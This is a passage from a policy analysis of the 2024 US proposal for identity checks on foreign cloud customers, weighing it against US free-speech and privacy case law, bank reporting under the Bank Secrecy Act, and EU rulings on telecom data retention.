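Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because state law required a name on campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law by seven votes to two. It held that the First Amendment protects an author's decision to stay anonymous, and that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly without requiring all authors to identify themselves.

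McIntyre's case was about having to put a name on the leaflet itself. *Watchtower v. Village of Stratton* (2002) is closer to an identity check, because the village made people register with the mayor's office before going door to door to promote a cause. The Court struck down that requirement too, partly because a canvasser who registered gave up her anonymity.

These rulings don't directly help a programmer in Nairobi. In 2020 the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and the same reasoning applies to individuals. An American who reads the programmer's blog has a better claim. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that let the post office withhold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing, because the law burdened the addressee's own rights.

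*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) limits a government's power to demand lists of donors. California required charities to give its attorney general the names and addresses of their largest donors, in confidence. The Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3 because the state had not narrowly tailored it to its interest in catching fraud. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, but officials rarely used the donor lists to start an investigation. The state had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on its website.

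*Bonta* would be useful against the training reports in § 7.308 if the compute threshold were low, because the department would collect many names to find a few suspects. It applies less well to the identity check, because the provider keeps the identity records and officials normally need legal process to get them.

The rule on beneficial owners does raise a problem for freedom of association. Suppose an exile group incorporated in Virginia rents a server, and one of its directors is a Turkish citizen in Istanbul. If she exercises "substantial control" over the group, it loses the exemption for Americans, and the provider must record her name, address and other details. A hosting company would then have her role in a political organisation on file. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, the civil-rights organisation, because it feared reprisals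 against the members. The exile group could make a similar argument, although a company, rather than a state, would hold the information.

### What the age-check ruling changes

The recent precedent most helpful to the government is *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). The U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

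The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains that the outcome depended on how strictly the Court examined the law. Under strict scrutiny, a government has to use the means that restricts speech least, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, it only has to show that the law is not substantially broader than an important interest requires. The majority chose intermediate scrutiny because Texas was aiming at minors, who have no right to see the material, and burdened adults only incidentally. It called proof of age a "modest burden" (Howe, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*, 2025). Justice Kagan, in dissent, thought the burden more serious because an adult would have to tell a website who she was and what she watched, knowing that the record could be hacked or subpoenaed.

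The Commerce Department could borrow the majority's reasoning and argue that nobody has a right to attack a computer network, and that an identity check aimed at attackers burdens lawful speakers only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service notes that an expansive reading of *Paxton* could support intermediate scrutiny for other laws aimed at unprotected speech. But Calvert (2025) calls the ruling narrow in *Understanding Why the Supreme Court's Ruling in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. The digital-rights group EFF, which thinks the case was wrongly decided, also says the ruling's reasoning covers only age checks for certain sexual material.

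The Texas law's rule on keeping records is also less intrusive than the 2024 proposal's. It forbids websites and their verifiers to keep identifying information after the check, while the proposal would require providers to keep a foreign customer's information for at least two years after the account ends. A court that considered the Texas burden modest could easily view the proposal's differently.

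### Whether renting a server counts as speech

These free-speech cases help a cloud customer only if renting a server counts as speech, or at least as a step towards it. People rent servers to publish newspapers, but also to run payroll and forecast the weather. Federal appeals courts have held that source code can be protected speech, but running a program is also an act, and governments can regulate its effects.

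The nearest analogy is probably printing supplies. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink because it fell on newspapers alone. A general sales tax that newspapers also paid would have been acceptable. An identity check on every cloud customer looks more like the general tax, so a court might apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court ruling after *Paxton* upheld a licensing law for online auctioneers under the most lenient test, because the law regulated a profession and burdened speech only incidentally. A VPN operator or a company that hosts news sites would have a stronger case against the check, since nearly everything its servers do is communication.

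The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind the 2024 proposal, may protect publishers better than the Constitution does. It forbids the president to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", even indirectly. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exception when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions that would have stopped American companies from hosting TikTok. For a related reason, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that the department could use the statute to regulate the transmission of information. The exception is a good argument against cutting off a foreign publisher, but a weaker one against checking her identity.

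Montana created a "right to compute" in an act its governor signed in April 2025. Under the act, any restriction on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. ALEC, which writes model bills for conservative state legislators, has promoted a similar text, and legislators in New Hampshire have proposed adding the right to the state constitution.

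Montana's act wouldn't stop the 2024 proposal, because a state law can't override a valid federal regulation. The act would matter if Montana itself tried to impose identity checks. Even then, the state could argue that a customer who only has to give her name can still use the server as she likes.

### What happens after a failed check

Section 7.302 lets each provider decide what to do about a foreign customer it can't identify. The provider's written program should describe when it will refuse to open an account, what the customer may do while the check continues, and when it will close an existing account. During the check, the provider can restrict the account or monitor it more closely. An honest customer with poor documents could therefore be monitored more closely than an attacker with a convincing false passport.

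The provider must also report to the Commerce Department every year on foreign customers whose identity it has not verified. Under § 7.304, it must give the number of their accounts and, for each customer, the date the account was opened, what else it knows about the account, how it will try to complete the check, and when it will shut the account off if it can't. It must also describe how it will stop people who failed the check from opening new accounts.

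Stopping people who gave too little information from returning is hard, because the provider has to recognise someone whose identity it doesn't know. It would have to keep something else about her, such as a card number, an IP address, details of her computer or a photograph, and compare every later applicant against it. So the measure would give providers a reason to collect more information. The text doesn't specify when, or on what evidence, she may try again. Read literally, it would keep her out even if she came back with a valid passport, though the department can hardly have intended that.

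The proposal is also unclear about how long a provider would keep a rejected applicant's details. The two-year retention period starts when an account is closed or last accessed, but a rejected applicant never had an account. Providers might also share these details with each other, because the limits on sharing records don't apply to "threat information" that American providers exchange, and a cautious provider might put failed checks in that category. Someone rejected by one company by mistake could then have trouble opening an account with its competitors.

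According to the Department of Commerce's preamble, every program must describe redress for legitimate customers who fail the check and establish how the provider will verify people who can't produce the requested documents. The regulation itself is much vaguer, saying that a provider's procedures "should" describe "other measures for account management or redress". A customer has no right to a reason, a deadline for an answer, time to download their files or an appeal to anyone outside the company.

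The provider has little incentive to offer more than this. It risks a large penalty for serving a customer it should have refused but none for a wrongful refusal, and a customer who pays ten dollars a month isn't worth an hour of a compliance officer's time. A final rule could have improved matters at low cost by requiring providers to give refused customers a written reason, a human review and a few weeks' access to their stored files.

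Providers could be exempted from the identification program by running an approved scheme to deter abuse, which would spare their customers the passport check. Under such a scheme, the provider would look for "red flags", including suspicious or anomalous activity. That would help a student with no passport. It might not help someone who runs a relay for evading censorship, because a small server that passes on encrypted traffic for strangers at all hours looks anomalous. The Consumer Choice Center also objected that the department would count a provider's voluntary cooperation with law enforcement in its favour when deciding on an exemption. Companies would then have a reason to give investigators more than the law requires.

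### Closing a whole country's accounts

Under § 7.307, the Secretary of Commerce could shut out people who had passed every check. One of the two "special measures" resembles an ordinary sanction. It targets named foreign persons with a pattern of using American cloud services for attacks, or of supplying those services to attackers. The Secretary could forbid providers to serve them or set conditions on doing so.

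The other measure would let the Secretary bar every foreign person in a foreign country or region from holding an account if "any significant number" of people there obtain American cloud services for attacks. The proposal does not define a significant number or compare it with the number of honest customers. If 50 attackers counted as significant in a country with 100,000 legitimate customers, the measure would cut off 2,000 legitimate customers for each attacker. The attackers would also be the most likely to regain access, by using a stolen identity and a connection that appears to come from somewhere else.

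Before acting against a country, the Secretary must consider whether it has a mutual legal assistance treaty with the United States, under which the two governments help each other gather evidence. Most African countries have no such treaty, so their residents would start at a disadvantage regardless of their own conduct. In choosing a measure, the Secretary must also weigh its effects on legitimate business, American providers, supply chains and foreign policy. Press freedom and access to information are not listed, although the Secretary may consider other relevant matters when deciding whether there are grounds to act.

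The proposal contains some real safeguards. The Secretary has to consult six other senior officials, publish unclassified reasons and notify two congressional committees, and a measure lapses after 365 days without a published extension. But nobody has to hear from the affected customers before a measure is imposed, and § 7.307 has no procedure for a named person to get off the list. The notice period is also unclear, because the regulation gives providers at least 180 days before they must act, while the preamble says a determination takes effect after 30 days. The difference would matter to an exiled newspaper that had to move its archive to a new host.

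### People without the right papers

The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity, many of them children. Few of these people are likely to rent servers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many customers a check would exclude. A more relevant World Bank estimate is that 3.3 billion people had no government-recognised digital identity for use online.

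*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, points out that without electronic identification, providers have to examine documents by hand, remotely and in many languages. ITIF thinks most providers are not equipped to do this. A small host in Texas that has never seen a Nepalese citizenship certificate may find it easier to reject one than to learn how to authenticate it. The proposal allows checks without documents, for example against commercial databases, but those databases have the least information about people who have never had a loan or a fixed address.

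The street address requirement is another obstacle. Every foreign individual must give a residential or business street address, and the only alternative in the text is a US military post-office box. Many homes in Nairobi's informal settlements have no street address, and many refugees have no fixed address. American banks may accept the address of a relative or another contact in such cases, but the department left that option out.

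Some Americans would also have trouble with the checks. A 2024 survey by the Brennan Center and other groups estimated that more than 21 million voting-age citizens, about 9 percent, couldn't readily produce proof of citizenship. Many of them couldn't supply the documents that the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) expected providers to demand. They would avoid this problem if providers accepted evidence of location instead, because the proposal exempts anyone in the United States.

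Companies have already cut off developers because of where they come from or seem to come from. In July 2019 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Some users lost access to private projects and complained that they'd had no warning. GitHub's chief executive said the restrictions were based on users' location, not their nationality. GitHub didn't regain permission to serve developers in Iran until January 2021, when it got a US government licence.

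Location is a poor guide to residence. In December 2018 Slack, a workplace messaging company, closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran, including some who lived in Canada and other countries, and then apologised. The policy did not mention nationality, but it particularly affected Iranians abroad, who were among the people most likely to have logged in from Iran during a visit home. The dated log of IP addresses in the 2024 proposal would give every provider the data to make the same mistake.

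The 2026 export rule poses less of this risk. Under the headquarters test that Morrison Foerster described, a provider has no reason to refuse an individual because of her passport. A data centre close to the rule's computing threshold might still turn away a small start-up with a Chinese parent company, because the start-up's chips could count towards the total.

### Whether identification changes what people do

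The Internet Infrastructure Coalition predicted that identity checks would discourage law-abiding people from using cloud services, lead others to give false details and push many to foreign companies. It expected people under repressive governments to be affected worst. The prediction is plausible, but the coalition offered no measurements. There seem to be none for cloud customers, so the evidence comes from other services.

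The closest parallel is the age check that many American states now require on pornography sites, because adults must show identification before doing something lawful. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) compares Google searches in states that had passed such laws with searches in weighted combinations of states that had not. Searches for the largest compliant site fell by 51 percent, while searches for its largest noncompliant rival rose by 48 percent and searches for VPNs rose by 24 percent.

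Those figures overstate the effect of identification alone, because Pornhub, the site that complied, did so in most of these states by blocking everyone. Louisiana is a better test, since Pornhub stayed open there and checked visitors' identities. Pornhub's owner said that traffic there fell by about 80 percent, but the company was campaigning against such laws, and the drop doesn't show how many people gave up and how many went to other sites.

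In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney counted monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months, before and after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the measure, although reading the articles was lawful and did not require giving a name. The study had no comparison group of readers who had missed the news, so other events could explain part of the fall.

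These results make it likely that some lawful customers would avoid a cloud provider that asked for a passport, but the percentages don't apply to cloud customers. Pornography is unusually embarrassing, and a visitor can switch sites in seconds, whereas a company that has built its business on one cloud would accept a lot of paperwork before moving. Dissidents have far more to lose than either, but there are too few of them to noticeably affect an average.

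If the pornography studies are any guide, much of the effect of identity checks would be to push customers to providers that don't check. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that foreign customers might turn to less secure services and be easier to attack. American investigators would also lose track of them.

### Who would lose anonymity that they have now

Supporters of identity checks can reply that most cloud customers have little anonymity to lose. Providers normally take payment details, and a card number leads to a bank that has identified its customer. Investigators with legal process can already identify most people who rent a server, so a passport check would mainly save them a step.

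This is right about most customers, but the people with the strongest reasons to hide are the least likely to pay with their own card. They use cryptocurrency, a prepaid card or a friend's account. Criminals do the same, and a provider can't reliably tell them apart from a journalist who is afraid of being identified, so any exemption for the journalist would also cover criminals.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how many attackers a check would stop. Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the identity requirement an important step against a pressing security risk, despite its limitations. ITIF expected attackers to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had verified. A professional attacker can do these things more easily than a student with an expired passport.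 If ITIF is right, a universal check would exclude a larger share of honest customers without papers than of attackers.

A check limited to frontier-scale customers would avoid nearly all of these harms. A relay for a few hundred people needs no AI chips, whereas a customer who wants to perform 10²⁶ operations has to rent tens of thousands of them and negotiate a contract, which nobody now does anonymously. With a high threshold, the AI part of the 2024 proposal would therefore do little harm to dissidents and relay operators, who have more to fear from the general identity check. Feldgoise and Dohmen, however, recommended going ahead with the identity check and holding back the monitoring of AI models until allied countries had agreed to similar rules.

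## How the intrusion compares with bank records

Federal law has required American banks to identify their customers for decades, and the 2024 proposal borrowed heavily from the bank rules, including the customer identification program, the 25 percent test for beneficial owners and the "special measures". Its supporters can therefore argue that it would only treat cloud customers as the law already treats bank customers. The bank system is probably more intrusive than most bank customers realise, which would make the comparison less reassuring.

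The governing law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which mostly limits secrecy despite its name. It requires banks to keep records and file reports that help the government trace money from crime and tax evasion. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers the Act.

### What a bank collects and how long it keeps it

To open a personal bank account in the United States, a customer must give the bank their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, normally a Social Security number. A foreigner can give another number, such as a passport number. The bank then verifies the customer's identity from documents or by other means. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) would extend these requirements to companies that issue stablecoins, which are digital tokens pegged to a currency.

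For a business account, the bank must also identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the business, plus one person who controls it, which makes five people at most. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) lists the required details as name, date of birth, address and Social Security number or a permitted foreign equivalent. The 2024 cloud proposal was broader because it covered everybody with "substantial control". Since February 2026, a FinCEN relief order, reflected in its *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), has meant that banks no longer have to identify the owners again each time the same business opens another account.

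Banks must keep identity details for five years after an account closes, while the cloud proposal requires at least two. But banks can delete most other records five years after making them, even if the account is still open. Suppose a customer opens a bank account in March 2027 and closes it ten years later. The bank must keep a copy of her first cheque only until March 2032. If a foreign customer held a cloud account over the same ten years, the provider would have to keep the record of her first login until March 2039.

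### What banks report without a request

Banks send the government two main kinds of report about their customers without a specific request. They automatically file a currency transaction report (CTR) whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, however ordinary the reason. A suspicious activity report (SAR) requires judgement, because the bank files it when it suspects that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime or makes no sense for that customer. An employee explains the reasons in writing.

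In the year to September 2025, banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs) and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, counted 28.7 million reports of all types, or about 78,000 a day.

Inflation explains much of the volume. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, calculated that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars, and that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced the number of CTRs by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. A fixed compute threshold would have the same problem, and it would develop much faster. Inflation took 51 years to reduce the cash threshold to about a seventh of its original value. If the price of an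 operation halved every two years, the cost of reaching a compute threshold would fall that much in less than six years.

A customer can usually work out that the bank has filed a currency transaction report, since the teller asks for identification. She can't find out about a suspicious activity report, because federal law forbids the bank and officials to tell her. The secrecy is meant to stop a money launderer from moving the money, but it also means an innocent customer never gets the chance to explain. The cloud proposal neither required this secrecy for training reports nor gave customers a right to know about them.

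### Who can search the reports

All the reports go into one database. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could search it with FinCEN's tool, and they did so 2.52 million times. Some federal agencies also have the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61.4 million searches. An authorised user doesn't need a warrant or a subpoena to look somebody up.

The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) counts about 14,000 outside users with direct access to the database. About 35,000 more worked at the 11 agencies that received copies of the whole database. These counts date from 2019, and FinCEN's annual review gives the number of agencies but not the number of users.

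The auditors found that FinCEN had no record of why it began providing bulk copies, did not document its reviews of agencies' requests for them, and never checked whether the agencies still needed them. FinCEN also let staff from 11 agencies search the data at its offices without the required written agreements. It accepted the recommendations and told the auditors that new agreements now require a reassessment every five years.

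Access on this scale also makes leaks more likely. In 2020 BuzzFeed News and its partners published an investigation based partly on a large leak of SARs. Their reporting on banks that kept processing payments they had flagged as suspicious was valuable, but the leaked files also described customers who had not been convicted of anything.

### How much investigators use them

Investigators find the database useful. According to the IRS (2026), its criminal investigators checked 94 percent of their cases against bank reports in fiscal 2025, and 11.7 percent of their investigations began with one. At the FBI, the share of active investigations linked to a CTR or SAR ranged from 15 percent for international terrorism to 48 percent for organised drug crime.

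The IRS also reports that almost 89 percent of its investigations had a bank report about the main subject. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because tax investigators look at people who handle a lot of money, many of whom would have cash reports on file anyway. The IRS gives no figure for similar people it did not investigate.

Cato cites the 11.7 percent as evidence that the system performs poorly, but it misreads the figure as the share of investigations that began with a SAR, and treats 9.2 percent as a separate share that began with a CTR. FinCEN's 9.2 percent is a share of the 11.7 percent. CTRs therefore started only about 1.1 percent of IRS investigations, fewer than Cato reported, and SARs started about 10.4 percent.

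GAO found that agencies accessed about 5.4 percent of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023. FinCEN's review gives no comparable share for suspicious activity reports (SARs), but it found that subjects of five FBI programmes appeared in about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, or 0.4 percent of the number filed that year. Other agencies use SARs too, so the total share used must be higher. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group with an interest in fewer reports, a median of 4 percent of large banks' SARs led to follow-up from law enforcement.

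FinCEN's own survey found that 91 percent of users considered the data valuable. About 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN cautions that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO had earlier found that FinCEN's surveys had response rates of 2 to 10 percent.

An unread report may still be useful later, because nobody knows in advance whose name will come up in an investigation. This is a reasonable argument for keeping a large archive, but the same argument would justify keeping almost any record about anybody.

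### Why the courts allowed it

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), bankers, bank customers and the ACLU challenged the Bank Secrecy Act soon after it took effect. The Supreme Court upheld the Act 6–3. The majority held that making a bank keep records is not a search or seizure, because the government still needs legal process to see them. The Court also rejected the banks' objections to reporting large domestic cash transactions. It did not decide whether those reports violated customers' rights, because none of the customers who sued claimed to have made a transaction large enough to be reported.

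The majority depended on two justices who had reservations. Justice Powell, joined by Justice Blackmun, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise serious constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. Justice Douglas, dissenting, wrote that "a person is defined by the checks he writes". The government has since added suspicious activity reports, and the Supreme Court has not said how much reporting would be unconstitutional.

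Powell wrote the majority opinion two years later in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which gave customers much less protection than his earlier warning suggested. Agents investigating an illegal whisky still in Georgia had used subpoenas to get copies of Mitch Miller's cheques, deposit slips and statements from two banks, and the banks did not tell him. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. It reasoned that people use cheques to do business with others, and that a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on. The Court reached the same conclusion even though the Bank Secrecy Act required the banks to keep copies.

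*Shultz* would help the Commerce Department defend a requirement to store identity records. It would help less with training reports, because when the Court considered stored records, it assumed that officials would need legal process to see them. Even after *Carpenter*, *Miller* is the main obstacle to arguing that customers keep their rights in a passport copy that the law made them hand over.

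Congress partly reversed *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a person's bank records now normally needs her consent, a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request, and it must usually notify her so she can object in court. Cloud customers have no such right to notice when officials ask for their account records. But the 1978 act doesn't bind state governments or protect most businesses, and it largely exempts grand jury subpoenas.

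The act also exempts reports that other federal laws require, so banks can file currency transaction reports and suspicious activity reports without following its restrictions. The Stored Communications Act, which Congress passed eight years later, has no similar exemption. The bank precedent counts against the Commerce Department because it shows that Congress knew how to exempt compulsory reports when it wanted to.

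### Undoing a register of company owners

The bank system has mostly grown since 1970, but one large addition, the ownership reporting required by the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, has recently shrunk almost to nothing. The requirement took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies. They had to report their owners directly to FinCEN, using the same two tests of ownership and control as the cloud proposal. Each report contained an owner's name, date of birth, address and the number of an identity document.

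Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* describes the lawsuits that followed. Federal judges in two cases blocked the reporting duty nationwide in the winter of 2024–25. The Supreme Court lifted one order in January, and the judge who had issued the other suspended it in February. Less than two weeks after the duty came back into force, the Treasury announced on 2 March 2025 that it would not enforce it against US citizens or domestic companies. An interim rule exempted them later that month, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

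The Treasury, not the courts, ended most reporting under the act. It used its power under the act to exempt companies, so a later Treasury Secretary could probably bring reporting back with a new rule. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed an Alabama judge and upheld the act, holding that Congress could pass it under its power over commerce and that it did not violate the Fourth Amendment on its face. The ruling leaves room for someone to challenge a particular use of the act. A petition to the Supreme Court was still pending in August 2026.

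FinCEN kept the data after the duty to report it ended. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that FinCEN still held about 16.4 million reports in March 2026, a year after the interim rule, and that all of them were searchable. Foreign companies had filed only about 15,000. Few officials searched the reports. Six agencies had access during a pilot, but their searches fell sharply in October 2024, and three later dropped out.

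FinCEN has now promised to delete most of the reports. According to Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, it will go through the database once and remove information about domestic companies and people it reasonably believes are US persons. Nobody has to request deletion, but this review will not cover Americans' data in reports filed after 10 February 2027. FinCEN plans to publish a notice when it has finished.

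A government can evidently undo an identity register, though this one needed a sympathetic administration, and almost a year and a half passed between the exemption and the announced deletion. Cloud records would be harder to remove. FinCEN can delete records from a single database, but cloud customers' identity records would be spread across many providers and the verification companies they hired. Repealing the rule would end these companies' duty to keep the records but wouldn't require them to delete any.

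The relief also went to Americans, while foreign companies registered in the US still have to report their foreign owners. GAO estimates that about 124,000 companies are still covered, and Bisanz and colleagues estimate about 20,000. The cloud proposal would collect most of its data from foreigners, who can't vote for an administration that would delete it.

### From money laundering to immigration status

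Repurposing means using data for an aim other than the one that justified collecting it. The bank rules are a current example. On 19 May 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14406, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). The order directed the Treasury to warn banks about the financial risks posed by people without permission to work in the US and by their employers, and to propose rules preserving banks' authority to ask about immigration status and work authorisation when these are relevant to fraud or other illicit finance.

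The June warning listed 18 red flags for banks, according to Mondaq. It treats use of an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) as a possible risk factor. The tax authorities issue these numbers to people who owe US taxes but can't get a Social Security number. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bank Citizenship EO Muddies Noncitizen Lending* (2026) notes that the Treasury's guidance did not require proof of citizenship, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had endorsed requiring it.

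FinCEN's proposed rule, published in November, is narrower than the order might suggest. It covers only the beneficial owners of business customers (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026), so it would not change the checks on an ordinary personal account. It would not require banks to ask owners about immigration status, but it confirms that they may ask when other risk factors warrant it. Banks could no longer accept an ITIN in place of an owner's Social Security number. The proposal would also make the February relief from repeated owner checks permanent, a small gain for privacy. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

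The Treasury's description of the proposal, reprinted in Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), refers to "additional information" about owners without mentioning immigration. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits, welcomed the greater flexibility for banks. A bank that already suspects a labour broker of paying workers off the books has good reason to examine the owner's identity number, and the executive order lists payroll tax evasion and forced labour among its concerns. But an owner's immigration status is poor evidence of money laundering by itself, and a bank can feel obliged to use an optional power when its regulator has just told it which risks to worry about.

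Under existing law, a bank could use the June red flags in deciding whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), and hundreds of agencies could then find the report without the customer knowing. WilmerHale warns banks that Congress, state authorities or a future administration may examine whether they collected such information to help immigration enforcement. It is unclear how much immigration officials use the SAR database now. Homeland Security staff ran about 290,000 queries related to bank reports in fiscal 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), but that department also investigates smuggling and fraud.

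Tax records are a clearer case of repurposing. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration authorities addresses from tax files, although many of the people concerned had filed returns because the law required it. A federal judge blocked the sharing that November.

Financial surveillance doesn't always expand. In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*. The same administration has thus reduced the burden on most businesses while finding a new use for checks on immigrants.

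A cloud identity file could be used the same way, because it could include a visa or a green card. Once an agency has obtained the records, nothing in the 2024 proposal limits their use to catching hackers. A later administration could rewrite a limit set by regulation, so lasting protection would have to come from Congress.

### When banks close accounts

A bank can also reduce its risk by dropping the customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, while a bank that closes an honest customer's account loses little more than the fees. When banks drop whole groups of customers instead of assessing each one, bankers call it "de-risking."

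GAO surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80 percent had closed accounts for reasons related to money-laundering risk. Many of those closures may have been justified, since suspicious activity was a common reason. But a similar share of the banks had limited or refused accounts for customers in high-risk groups because those accounts drew closer oversight. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American nonprofits that worked abroad reported banking problems, mostly delays and extra paperwork, and about 6 percent had lost an account.

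Account closures are hard to challenge because a bank can't tell a customer that a suspicious activity report (SAR) contributed to the decision. In an August 2025 order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, President Trump accused financial institutions of "unacceptable practices" that restrict law-abiding people's access to services. Nine months later, his order on immigration gave banks new reasons to regard one group of customers as risky.

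This evidence applies quite directly to the cloud, because the 2024 proposal would create the same one-sided incentive. But losing a server is usually less serious than losing a bank account, which can leave somebody unable to receive wages or pay rent. Providers would also be free to explain their decisions.

### How far the comparison holds

| | Banks today | The 2024 cloud proposal |
|---|---|---|
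| Identity details | Name, date of birth, address, identification number | Name, address, payment details, email, telephone, login log |
| Identity records kept | Five years after the account closes | At least two years after the account ends |
| Reported without a request | Cash above $10,000; suspicious transactions | Foreigners' training runs for certain large models |
| Reports a year | About 26 million CTRs and SARs | A few at 10²⁶ operations, far more at 10²³ |
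| Who sees the reports | 464 agencies can search them | The Commerce Department, with no clear limit on sharing |
| Is the customer told? | Never about a SAR | Only if the provider chooses |

Compute records reveal much less about most people's private lives than bank records do. A year of bank statements can show which doctor somebody sees, where she worships and which politicians she supports, while her cloud bills for the same year show which machines she rented and for how long.

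The login log goes beyond the identification rules for banks, which don't require a bank to store each customer's connections for the life of the account, though banks keep such logs for their own security. A cloud account also leads directly to the customer's files, and even the account name can reveal who runs an anonymous website. For a company, a training report would be more sensitive than most bank reports, because it describes a plan competitors would like to know about, while a CTR describes a cash transaction that has already happened.

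The evidence that bank reporting works applies only partly to cloud compute. Criminals who launder money have to move it repeatedly, often through several banks, and the reports help investigators see who paid whom. A total of chip-hours doesn't show such connections. Most bank reports that start investigations are suspicious activity reports, which describe something odd a customer did. The closest equivalent in the cloud is a provider's report of suspected abuse, which the Cloud Security Act would permit, rather than a file of verified names. Identity checks make such reports more useful, except against attackers who use stolen identities.

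Whether reporting on cloud compute would repeat the failures of bank reporting depends on the threshold. Officials ignore most currency transaction reports because there are more than 20 million a year, but they could read every compute report if only a few companies crossed a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With a threshold of 10²³, the Commerce Department could end up storing reports that mostly go unread.

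The bank system also has a more targeted method, which the 2024 proposal did not copy. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, investigators send FinCEN the names of people they reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and financial institutions search their own records for them. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests, naming 6,883 subjects and producing 64,259 matches. Customers who don't match stay out of the government's files. However, thousands of institutions learn who is under suspicion, and some may close a suspect's account before any wrongdoing is proved.

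## How the intrusion compares with telephone and internet records

Telephone and internet records resemble cloud login logs more than most bank records do. They show when somebody connected, for how long and often from where. European governments have required companies to store such records on every customer, and the EU's highest court has spent twelve years deciding how much of this storage to allow.

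### Europe's blanket retention law

The EU's Data Retention Directive, adopted in 2006, required telephone companies and internet providers to record the source, destination, date, time, duration and type of every communication, along with the location of any mobile phone involved, according to Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework*. They did not store what people said or wrote. Each country chose a retention period between six months and two years, and the police could ask for the records when investigating serious crime.

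The Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Data Retention Directive in April 2014, in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The court's press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), calls the interference with privacy "wide-ranging and particularly serious". 5RB's *CJEU declares Data Retention Directive invalid* explains that the records could reveal whom a person contacted, by what means, when, where and how often.

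*Mapping CJEU limits on data retention frameworks*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2025), describes why the Court thought the directive went further than strictly necessary. The directive covered everybody, including people with no connection to crime and people bound by professional secrecy. It did not define serious crime or require officials to get approval before looking at the data. The retention period did not depend on how useful each type of data was. The directive also did not require companies to keep the data inside the EU or destroy it afterwards.

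In *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), the Court applied similar limits to national laws. A country could not order blanket retention of traffic and location data to fight crime, but it could order retention limited to certain people, places or periods. Officials needed approval from a court or another independent body to access the data, and they had to notify the people affected once doing so would no longer endanger the investigation.

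Later judgments gave governments more room where the data reveals less. In 2018 the Court let Spanish police obtain the names and addresses behind SIM cards that somebody had used in a stolen phone. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), named after a French digital-rights group, set out a scale:

- Companies may have to keep the basic identity details of all their customers, even to help solve ordinary crimes.
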